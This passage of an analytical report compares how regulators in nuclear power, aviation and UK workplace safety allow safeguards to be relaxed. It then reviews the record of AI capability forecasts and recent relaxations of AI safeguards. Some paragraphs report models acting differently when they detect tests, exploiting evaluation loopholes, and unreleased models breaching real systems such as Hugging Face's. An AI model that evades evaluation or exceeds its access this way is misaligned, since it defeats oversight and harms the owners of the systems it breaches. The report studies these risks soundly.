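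The method can still fail if the model does not match the plant. In late 2001 the NRC wanted reactors of a certain type checked for cracks around the tubes that pass through the reactor lid. It let the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio postpone its inspection by about seven weeks, to mid-February 2002, partly on the basis of a risk estimate and the principles in Regulatory Guide 1.174. In March workers found that leaking boric acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel, leaving only the lid's thin stainless-steel lining to hold back the pressure. No accident followed. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later criticised both the risk estimate and the lack of clear guidance for such decisions. The postponed inspection was both the safeguard and a better source of evidence than any refinement of the estimate.

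### Aviation: permission that depends on a failure rate

A US rule from 1953 kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, flying on one engine. Piston engines failed often, and a crew that had lost one needed to land before losing the other. Jet engines proved much more reliable, so in 1985 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began allowing approved twins to fly up to 120 minutes from an airport. In 1988 it raised the limit to 180 minutes for those with a better record. Some aircraft are now approved for more than 300 minutes. Flights beyond the original 60-minute limit are called extended operations, or ETOPS.

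Approval depends mainly on how often crews shut down an engine in flight, for any reason. Current FAA rules require manufacturers to keep the 12-month average for each combination of aircraft and engine across the world fleet at or below these rates.

| Permitted distance from an airport | Maximum shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | Calculated chance of losing both engines independently, per flight hour |
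|---|---|---|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 10 in a billion |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 2.4 in a billion |
| More than 180 minutes (330 in the calculation) | 0.01 | 1.1 in a billion |

The last column uses the approximation 2*λ*²*T* for the chance, per hour of flight, that one engine shuts down and the other then shuts down before landing. Here *λ* is each engine's shutdown rate per hour and *T* is the length of the diversion in hours. Because the rate is squared, the stricter reliability requirement more than offsets the added risk of a longer diversion.

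A new combination of aircraft and engine normally needs 250,000 engine-hours of service before approval, although the FAA can accept less. At 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, that record would contain about five shutdowns, so the FAA can measure a failure rate instead of inferring one from a record with no failures. This is possible because a twin-engine aircraft can fly safely on one engine, so most shutdowns harm nobody.

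The calculation assumes that the engines fail independently. If one shutdown in 1,000 had a cause that also stopped the second engine, the risk at the 180-minute standard would be about 40 in a billion, 17 times the calculated figure. In 1983 all three engines of an Eastern Air Lines jet stopped because mechanics had left off the oil seals, and the crew landed in Miami after restarting one. To reduce the risk of shared errors, FAA rules for extended operations restrict the same mechanic from doing the same work on both engines during one maintenance visit, and require extra checks when this is unavoidable.

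The Boeing 777 received 180-minute approval in 1995, before it had carried any paying passengers. Boeing and the engine maker had to run extra tests, including one that simulated 3,000 flights. By the rule of three, 3,000 flights without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 flights. An engine that just met the 180-minute standard would shut down about once in 6,000 eight-hour flights. The tests alone could not establish that rate, so the approval also relied on what engineers had learned from earlier engines about why shutdowns happen and how to prevent them.

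An airline's permission to fly far from an airport can also be reduced. The airline must review its operations and report to the FAA within 30 days if its 12-month average rises above 0.05, 0.03 or 0.02 engine shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, depending on how far from an airport its aircraft may fly. Exceeding the limit starts an investigation but does not automatically cancel the permission. This makes sense for small fleets, which can exceed the limit by chance. An airline with five aircraft might fly 40,000 engine-hours a year. Even if its true rate was an acceptable 0.02, it would have about a 19% chance of two or more shutdowns in a year, which would put its average above the 0.03 limit for flights up to 180 minutes from an airport.

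The FAA can act before a high shutdown rate appears. In April 2018 it cut the limit for Boeing 787s with certain Rolls-Royce engines from 330 minutes to 140. Engineers had found that some compressor blades could crack at high thrust, and when one engine stops, the other runs at high thrust. If one engine had failed, the second would therefore have been more likely to fail too, and the average shutdown rate could not have shown this.

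### Britain: why a company cannot simply remove a protection

British law requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", a standard that engineers usually call ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". Under the main test, from the 1949 court case *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a company can decline a safety measure only if the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. *ALARP "at a glance"*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes this as a presumption in favour of the measure.

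No statute defines "grossly". *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP*, the October 2025 guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), cites factors that a former head of HSE once suggested. Costs might have to be up to three times the benefits for risks to workers, about twice the benefits for low risks to the public and about ten times for high ones. ONR regards the judgement as mainly qualitative and does not accept a cost-benefit calculation on its own.

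Companies sometimes argue that they should be free to remove a protection because it would not be worth installing today. Engineers call this argument "reverse ALARP". OGUK's *Guidelines on Risk Related Decision Making* (2022), written for the offshore oil and gas industry, has a section on avoiding it. Australia's rail safety regulator added guidance on it in 2014, according to the version history of ONRSR's *Meaning of Duty to Ensure Safety SFAIRP* (2021). HSE told its inspectors in *HID's approach to ALARP decisions*, which it has since withdrawn, that relaxing a control would be "exceptional". Its two examples of good grounds were new evidence that a substance is far less toxic than people thought and a large fall in the number of people at risk.

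Part of this rule is ordinary economics. Suppose a gas detection system would cost £3 million to install and £50,000 a year to run, and would prevent £100,000 of harm a year for the plant's remaining ten years. Installing it would cost £3.5 million in total for a benefit of £1 million, which a regulator might accept as grossly disproportionate. But a plant that already has the system can't recover the £3 million by removing it, so the case for removal should count only the £500,000 of remaining running costs, which is less than the £1 million of harm the system would still prevent.

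The rule can require keeping a safeguard that costs more than it saves. If running the system costs £150,000 a year, 1.5 times as much as it saves, the cost-loss rule would favour removing it, but a regulator who requires a cost of at least twice the benefit would keep it. A disproportion factor *g* divides the stand-down threshold, changing the condition for removal from *p* < *C*/(*eL*) to *p* < *C*/(*geL*). With a factor of 3, a threshold of 12% becomes 4%, and with a factor of 10 it becomes 1.2%.

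There are good reasons to give some extra weight to keeping a protection. HSE notes that estimates of how often an accident will happen can be wrong by a factor of ten or more. The company making the estimate saves money if it removes the protection, while its workers and neighbours bear most of the added risk. Other protections may also depend on the one being removed, which a calculation for a single item misses. For example, engineers may have designed the emergency plan assuming that the detectors would give ten minutes' warning.

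But the asymmetry can lead HSE to treat identical risks differently. HSE accepts that adding a modern protection to an old plant may not be reasonably practicable. One old plant may therefore lawfully operate without a protection that the operator of an otherwise identical plant is not allowed to remove. A company that expects any extra measure to become permanent also has a reason not to try one.

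The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's government-commissioned *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* argues more broadly against standards that only ever rise. In 2006 regulators lowered their target radiation doses because average doses in the industry had fallen, although estimates of the risk had hardly changed. The target for a member of the public is now 0.02 millisieverts a year, less than a hundredth of the 2.7 the average person in Britain receives, mostly from natural sources and medical procedures. The taskforce also describes how inspectors challenged the position of the fuel pool in a proven Japanese reactor design. One alternative would have required a 230-metre ramp. The regulator accepted the original design after considerable delay and expense.

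The taskforce adds that excessive caution does harm outside the plant. It estimates that one of the reactors under construction at Hinkley Point C could prevent 4.8 million tonnes of carbon emissions a year by replacing gas, but safety regulators cannot count this benefit in individual decisions. The taskforce wanted to replace gross disproportion with a test of what is proportionate to the level of risk, as the law firm Burges Salmon had proposed (*A proportionate approach to health safety risk*). Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation* reports that the government said it would take forward all the recommendations and finish the reforms by the end of 2027.

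Most of the taskforce's examples concern demands for new protections, so they are weaker evidence for removing old ones. They do show that a large disproportion factor is hard to defend where the risk is tiny and well understood. It is easier to defend where the estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten and the harm would be severe. In either case, HSE's two examples suggest that a company has a better case for removing a protection if it has learned something new about the danger than if it has only recalculated the old figures.

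### Comparing the rules

| Decision | Who must show what | Number | Who checks | How the decision is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declare an Ebola outbreak over | The health ministry: no new cases since the last known patient | 42 days | WHO | Response teams return if surveillance finds a case |
| Relax a requirement at a US reactor | The operator: the added risk is small and other protections remain | At most about 1 in 100,000 added core damage frequency per year, and less at riskier plants | NRC | The operator corrects problems found by monitoring, or the NRC intervenes |
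| Fly a twin-engine aircraft far from airports | The manufacturer and the airline: engines rarely shut down | 0.05, 0.02 or 0.01 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours | FAA | A high rate triggers a review, and the FAA can shorten the permitted distance |
| Remove a protection at a British plant | The company: the danger has fallen, or the cost is grossly disproportionate | None fixed; factors of about 2 to 10 as a guide | HSE or ONR, and ultimately the courts | Inspectors can order the company to restore it |

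In all four fields, the party that wants to relax the safeguard must justify doing so, and someone else can reject the justification. The independence of that check varies. A health ministry that wants its borders reopened has some of the same incentives as an airline that wants a shorter route, but the WHO has much less power over a government than the FAA has over an airline.

The numbers in the table depend on long operating records. Aviation has the best, with millions of flights and a failure that is common enough to count and usually harmless. Nuclear regulators have good records of pump and generator failures, but must rely on models of how those failures combine to cause a meltdown. The Ebola calculation uses data on how the virus spread in earlier outbreaks, and is weakest on late infections from survivors because there are few examples. British inspectors rely heavily on established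 good practice, which ONR accepts is less helpful for new or unusual plants. A developer that replaces its AI models every few months would struggle to build a comparable record for any one of them.

The other requirements don't need such a history. A regulator can put the burden of proof on the applicant, limit how much risk one decision may add, and track the total added risk from the first day. It can also require that some protections remain in case the model is wrong, and specify which measurements would lead it to reverse the decision. The 777 shows that a regulator can sometimes relax a safeguard before a new product has its own record, but by then engineers had decades of experience with jet engines and knew most of the ways they fail.

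## How accurate AI capability forecasts have been

Forecasters have been predicting AI capabilities systematically for only a few years, and most of the outcomes are not yet known. Aviation regulators have much more evidence to rely on, because they can look up how often a type of engine has failed over hundreds of thousands of hours. In the cases that can be checked, forecasters usually underestimated how well AI systems would do on tests, but in the largest laboratory trial so far they overestimated how much the systems would help people.

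### Test scores in the 2022 tournament

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people answered 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these fields, and others were superforecasters, people with strong records in earlier forecasting contests. By the time the institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the answers to 38 questions were known. Four of them concerned AI results that most participants had thought unlikely.

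| Result | Probability given by experts | Probability given by superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long passages) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

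The gap between the two groups' forecasts could have changed a decision. If a safeguard could have been dropped when the forecast probability of AI reaching olympiad gold by 2025 was below 5%, the superforecasters' estimate would have supported dropping it, while the experts' would have supported keeping it.

One surprise proves little about a forecaster's accuracy, so researchers usually compare forecasters over many questions with a scoring rule. A common one, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Someone who gave olympiad gold a 2.3% chance scores 0.95 on that question, while someone who said 50% scores 0.25. If we treat each group's probability as a single forecast, the experts average 0.58 over the four results in the table and the superforecasters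 average 0.82. Both are worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time.

However, these four were among the tournament's biggest surprises. The institute measured accuracy in standard deviations, relative to other participants. On the resolved questions, the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could be due to chance. Both experts and superforecasters did far better than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The algorithms had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still didn't beat the trend algorithm.

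The participants underestimated AI progress but were too optimistic about carbon capture. Superforecasters expected machines to capture 320,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and experts expected 600,000 tonnes. The actual figure was 10,000. Correcting for the AI errors by predicting faster progress in every technology would have made the carbon capture forecasts worse.

### A virology test expected after 2030

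The biosecurity survey used earlier to calculate stand-down thresholds described 13 possible AI capabilities. It included questions about how each would change the risk of an epidemic and when AI would reach it. The respondents were 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters with strong records. The experts came from leading molecular biology laboratories, research consortia, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think tanks. More than three-quarters of the experts had a doctorate, and 59% had worked in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

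One of the 13 milestones was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures the ability to troubleshoot failed experiments. It was expected after 2030, but o3 had reached it by April 2025, only months after the survey. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI had probably also reached another milestone by then, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

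The participants were therefore wrong by at least five years about a capability they associated with a fivefold increase in epidemic risk. But much of their error was about what AI could already do. According to *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the researchers compared AI models with teams of virologists only after the survey showed how much the comparison mattered. If a decision depends on whether AI can pass an existing test, somebody should run the test before asking experts when AI will pass it.

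### A laboratory trial with a smaller effect than expected

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit in Massachusetts, tested whether language models could help beginners do the laboratory work involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant techniques. A statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters switched off.

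Each participant had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and the list of supplies included materials they did not need. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive over several generations, to assemble pieces of DNA, and to produce a harmless virus. Four people with language models (5.2% of that group) and five without them (6.6%) completed all three.

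Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues had asked 77 forecasters to predict them.

| Forecasters | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with language models |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virology experts | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists' main mistake was overestimating how well beginners would do without language models. They expected more than four times as many to succeed as actually did, perhaps because experts forget how hard their work is to learn. Their median forecasts imply that models would raise the success rate by only a third, whereas the superforecasters' imply that models would double it. There were so few virologists, though, that the differences between the groups could be due to chance.

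The models may still have helped. Of the participants with language models, 69% completed the cell task, compared with 55% of the others, and they typically did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Combining all five tasks in the study, Hong and colleagues estimate that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the uncertainty range includes the possibility of no effect. So few people finished the core tasks that a trial of this size would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting even a doubling of the odds of finishing.

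Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models. After seeing the first results, forecasters told Parry and colleagues that they expected 7% of the language-model group to succeed in a 2026 repeat and 11% in a 2030 repeat. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ranged only from 6% to 7.5%, but their agreement doesn't make the forecast precise. Even if the true rate were exactly 7%, chance could produce anything from two to ten successes among 77 people, or 3% to 13%. The forecasters may also have stayed too close to the 5.2% result they had just seen.

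### Why test scores and practical help came apart

Developers can work directly on the skills that a test measures. In reinforcement learning, they reward a model for correct answers, which works best when a computer can check them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that progress on several measures sped up around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. These models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Forecasters in 2022 could hardly have foreseen the new method, and they would have predicted scores that were too low if they had extended the existing trend. Epoch AI adds that the speed-up may be smaller for work that is hard to check.

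How much a model helps someone complete a task depends partly on the steps it doesn't help with. Suppose a laboratory procedure has ten independent steps, and a beginner has an 80% chance of succeeding at each of the eight easier steps and a 30% chance at each of the other two. The chance of finishing is 0.8⁸ × 0.3², or 1.5%. If a model raises the chance on each of the easier steps to 95% but doesn't help with the other two, the chance of finishing rises to 6%. Even perfect help with the easier steps would raise it only to 9%. The model would score almost perfectly on a test of those eight steps, and a forecaster who saw the score could easily overestimate how much the model would help a beginner finish the procedure.

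Participants in the trial faced obstacles of this kind. Models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and a beginner may not know enough to spot such errors. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, probably because videos show how to carry out the physical steps. But keeping cells alive, which experts had expected to require years of practical know-how, turned out to be fairly easy.

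Language models helped novices much more with work on computers than with work at a laboratory bench. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology questions relevant to biosecurity. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores.

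A small practical effect may also grow suddenly. In the ten-step example, if a later model raised the success rate on the two difficult steps to 95% as well, the chance of finishing would rise from 6% to 60%. The earlier increase from 1.5% to 6% would have given little warning of this. The trial is therefore better evidence about the models of mid-2025 than about their successors.

### METR's time horizon

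Most tests have a maximum score, which makes them hard to use for long-range forecasts. METR's time horizon avoids this by measuring difficulty in human working time. As foxphilip explains in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, researchers record how long skilled people need for each of many tasks, then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer. One can write the fitted curve as

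P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*),

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon and *β* describes how steeply success falls. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. If *β* is 1, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon. A model with a 27-hour horizon, which Kinniment and colleagues report for the best public models in November 2026, would then be 80% reliable only on tasks of up to about seven hours.

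Estimates of the pace of AI progress have risen repeatedly. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives doubling times for the earlier periods in this table.

| Period | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run trend before 2025 | 210 days | 3.3-fold |
| 2024 | 185 days | 3.9-fold |
| 2025, to August | 135 days | 6.5-fold |
| METR's estimate, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10-fold |

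The horizon was about one hour in March 2025. A forecaster who extended the long-run trend would have expected about seven hours by November 2026, roughly a quarter of the 27 hours METR measured, and would not have expected 27 hours until late 2027. Extending the simple trend had worked well in the 2022 tournament, but here it underestimated growth. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after METR revised its method early in 2026, predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027 from its rate of tenfold a year, but it had not slowed by November 2026.

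In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. Two months later, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that her software forecasts were much too conservative, because a new model had already reached about 12 hours. Her January forecast did better than she had thought it would, since the November figure was 27 hours. The comparison is loose because METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

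METR had to change the tasks. Most of the original ones took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so there were fewer and fewer that the best models couldn't do. Longer tasks are expensive to build because someone has to spend days on each one to time it, so METR has often had to estimate the times instead. With few long tasks and rough timings, the 95% confidence interval around Cotra's 12 hours ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, that interval covers 13 months of progress.

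The November update added longer tasks and some that require judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments. Models did worse than people at the judgement tasks (Newsroom America). Computers cannot mark such work, and human markers are slow and may disagree. Time horizons measure AI progress worst on this kind of work, which includes much of what a researcher does.

### How timelines moved in 2025 and 2026

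Forecasts of when AI will reach some very advanced level are called timelines. Some of the most widely discussed come from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. In that scenario, AI takes over all coding early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of the year.

Progress in 2025 was slower than the AI 2027 scenario predicted. By August, Greenblatt had seen some acceleration but none of the very large jumps that had seemed possible. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. At 65%, the scenario's 2027 events would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. By the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's own median forecast for automated coding was late 2029, but the forecasts then moved earlier.

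| Date | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (scenario) | AI does all coding | Early 2027 |
| December 2025 | A leading company would sooner lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | Same | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | A leading company would sooner lose all its human researchers than its AI ones | 50% chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
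| November 2026 | Same | Probably 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down (all the project's authors) |

The top row is a scenario, so the table does not show exactly how far any one person's forecast moved in 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributes the spring revision to new models and faster growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo had also changed an assumption. He had thought that automating coding would require AI that could complete three-year tasks with 80% reliability, and he cut this to one-year tasks after seeing a new model. Nobody has measured the correct value. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) acknowledged that it was unclear whether any finite time horizon would be enough.

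The November revision had a different cause. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR (2026) estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80% of the speed-up. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

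Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence behind this revision. Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying the material could help competitors, and METR warned that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The estimate may be right, and METR saw more than any other outside group, but a decision maker who uses the new timelines is relying on one assessment of one company.

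Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the benchmarks behind such forecasts exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He compares them with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% reliability, the time horizons implied by benchmarks were 33 times as long as those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. According to OpenAI's own figures for October, AI succeeded unaided on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, so its 50% horizon on such work was around three hours, not 27. These gaps are a strong objection to reading time horizons as the length of job that a company can hand over to AI. They are weaker evidence that progress is slow, because the same success rate had been 23% in March, and staff may give models harder work as they improve.

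A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that forecasters are reacting too slowly, because if they expect to move their dates earlier next year, they should move them now. Sarma and colleagues found that expert surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power had all moved towards earlier dates over five years. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later and then earlier, which looks less like a consistent bias, but its expected dates changed by more than a year between August and November 2026. A company that postpones a year-long security project because of a timeline could find that the timeline has shortened by a year before work starts.

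### Capability evaluations as a basis for forecasts

All these forecasts start from evaluations of existing models, so errors in the evaluations carry over into the forecasts. A saturated benchmark, on which the best models score close to the maximum, cannot distinguish a slightly better model from a far better one. Sarma and colleagues report that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release. Some test questions have also ended up in training data, which can make a model look more capable than it is. Sarma and colleagues recommend benchmarks with new questions every month and secret question sets kept outside the leading AI companies.

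Evaluators can also underestimate a model if they fail to elicit its full ability. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best answers the models could give. In the laboratory trial, 40% of the language-model group never uploaded an image for analysis, although photographs of cells are an obvious thing to ask about. Using the models more did not predict success at the cell task, so more use alone might not have helped. But Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, because training, better software or specialised biology models might have helped participants more.

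A model's success on a test is therefore stronger evidence than its failure. Correctly answering questions it hasn't seen before shows that the model has the ability, while a failure shows only that these evaluators didn't find it, and others with more time or better tools might. A forecaster who uses the failure as the starting point for a trend will predict later dates for everything that follows.

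Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, evaluators can run thousands more trials without learning how it behaves elsewhere. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release for this reason, and because models sometimes exploit loopholes in the tests. Monitoring models after release would help, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. An evaluation that finds no dangerous capability is therefore weaker evidence than it would have been a few years ago, unless the evaluators can show that the model did not treat it as a test. None of this shows that a particular model is hiding an ability.

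### Which forecasts have a record

The available record is thin, and varies greatly with what people were trying to predict.

| What people forecast | Results so far | Usual error |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on existing tests | Several, from the tournament and the biosecurity survey | Too low, or too late |
| METR's time horizon one or two years ahead | A few, with changes in the tasks | Too low for the long-run trend |
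| Practical help to novices in a laboratory | One trial | Too high |
| Speed-up of AI research | One assessment of one company | Too low |
| Arrival of artificial general intelligence | None | Unknown |
| An epidemic caused with AI's help | None | Unknown |

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people. Sarma and colleagues point out that no forecasts of when AGI will arrive have resolved yet, so nobody's record at predicting it can be checked. The forecasts also depend heavily on the question. The survey that gave a median date of 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task gave 2116 for the full automation of labour. Slow adoption by businesses may explain part of that 69-year gap, but probably not all of it. Even different wordings of the same definition can move the answer by 10 to 15 years.

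Accuracy on short-term questions does not yet show whose long-term forecasts to believe. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions in the 2022 tournament and how dangerous they thought AI or other threats would be by 2100. More questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

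For rare catastrophes, even waiting to see what happens may do little to show which forecast is more accurate. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.3% and another at 1.5%. If no epidemic happens, the first gave that outcome a probability of 99.7% and the second 98.5%, so the evidence favours the first by a factor of only 1.01. At that rate, it would take nearly two centuries without an epidemic to favour the lower estimate by ten to one.

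## How forecasts have been used to relax or delay AI safeguards

Long-range AI forecasts have almost no track record, so relaxing a safeguard because of one would be risky. Few organisations have openly done so. Between April 2025 and July 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and the European Union relaxed or postponed at least six AI safeguards. None of the three said its main reason was a forecast that dangerous capabilities were far off.

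| Date | Safeguard | Change | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | OpenAI's requirements for dangerous models | OpenAI may lower them if a rival releases a similar model without comparable safeguards | Conduct of rivals |
| April 2025 | OpenAI's tracking of how well models persuade people | Dropped from its safety framework | Outside the framework's definition of severe harm |
| May 2025 | Anthropic's protection of model weights against insiders | Narrowed | Unnecessary for the threats concerned |
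| February 2026 | Anthropic's promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready | Removed | Conduct of rivals |
| July 2026 | EU duties for high-risk AI systems | Postponed by 12 or 16 months | Unfinished standards, and cost |
| July 2026 | EU definition of a safety component | Narrowed | Too broad |

Forecasts still influenced some of these decisions, but they were often about matters such as what competitors would do, rather than capability. Claims about the pace of AI progress were more prominent in public debate.

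### David Sacks on rapid takeoff

In August 2025, David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He meant predictions of a rapid takeoff, in which the leading AI model improves itself, leaves its competitors behind and soon becomes superintelligent. Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* reproduces the full post.

Sacks argued that the opposite was happening. He said the leading models had similar benchmark scores, companies kept overtaking one another, and models were specialising instead of one becoming best at everything. People still had to set the models' goals, prompt them heavily and check their work. He acknowledged strong progress in quality and price, but cautioned that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change" and that the market might eventually shrink to a few companies.

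The post does not mention any state or federal AI law. Sacks opposed state AI laws, and President Trump's December 2025 executive order against them gave Sacks a role in drafting a federal replacement. The post may have made regulation seem less urgent, but the order's main argument was that 50 different sets of rules would burden companies, which does not depend on how fast AI was improving.

Most of what Sacks wrote was accurate as a description of August 2025. But *AI 2027* placed the takeoff in 2027, so it was too early to call that prediction wrong. Later events have supported some of his claims and weakened others.

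Sacks's claim about competition has held up best. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then found evidence that its own models had also breached real systems during evaluations, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two companies therefore had models with similar abilities at about the same time, as Sacks would have expected. But close competition doesn't make AI safe, since it can mean that several companies have a dangerous model instead of one.

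Sacks's claim that models need constant supervision is weaker now that OpenAI's agents complete many research tasks unaided. METR's assessment of Anthropic suggests that AI has begun to speed up its own development, though doubling the pace is still far from the takeoff scenario he was criticising.

Sacks's post is better evidence against a monopoly than against the need for safeguards. He gave no probability or date, and although he said things could change, he named no event that would show they had.

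### Safeguards that wait for a capability

The if-then commitments in companies' safety frameworks tie safeguards to named capabilities. For example, Anthropic's original policy grouped safeguards into numbered AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and a model that could help make biological weapons needed ASL-3 instead of ASL-2. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the "High" threshold needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

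This deliberately delays safeguards to avoid restricting harmless models. But a company may notice the capability late, or may not have enough time to build the safeguard.

OpenAI tried to reduce this danger by promising to start work on safeguards when a model "appears likely to cross" a threshold. But it had not decided which safeguards a Critical model would need, and the framework required a halt to further development of any such model until it did. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

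OpenAI had not made the revision by 7 August 2026, when it concluded that an unreleased model, Astra, might have Critical cybersecurity capabilities. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company was still planning the revision eleven days later. By then it had paused one type of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was on hold. Many tasks involving Astra remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems. OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would add about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

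The commitment therefore slowed development, though at what OpenAI called "great cost". Whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt is less clear, because some Astra training continued under new controls and the framework had no list of Critical safeguards to compare those controls with. GPT-6.2 Astra, a model in the same line, was publicly available by December 2026.

Anthropic's first policy included a safety margin in case dangerous capabilities were detected late. Its tests were supposed to show that a model would stay below a dangerous threshold even if the company increased its effective computing power sixfold. In October 2024 Anthropic dropped this requirement, saying that the science of evaluation was too immature to support confident predictions about the margin. It also lengthened the maximum interval between full evaluations from three months to six to give staff time for better tests.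 A longer interval needs a larger margin, because at METR's latest doubling time, models' time horizons grow 3.2-fold in six months, compared with 1.8-fold in three.

Thresholds can also be hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the tests do not show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials take so long that better models come out before the results do. Anthropic has responded to such doubts by adding safeguards. It applied its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 without proof that they were necessary. In February 2026 it judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but published a report on the risk of sabotage because it was becoming harder to be sure that a model was below the threshold.

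Other companies' commitments are often weak. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored companies' frameworks against criteria based on practice in other high-risk industries. The median score was 18%. A company that matched the best existing framework for each criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could already have made much stronger commitments.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

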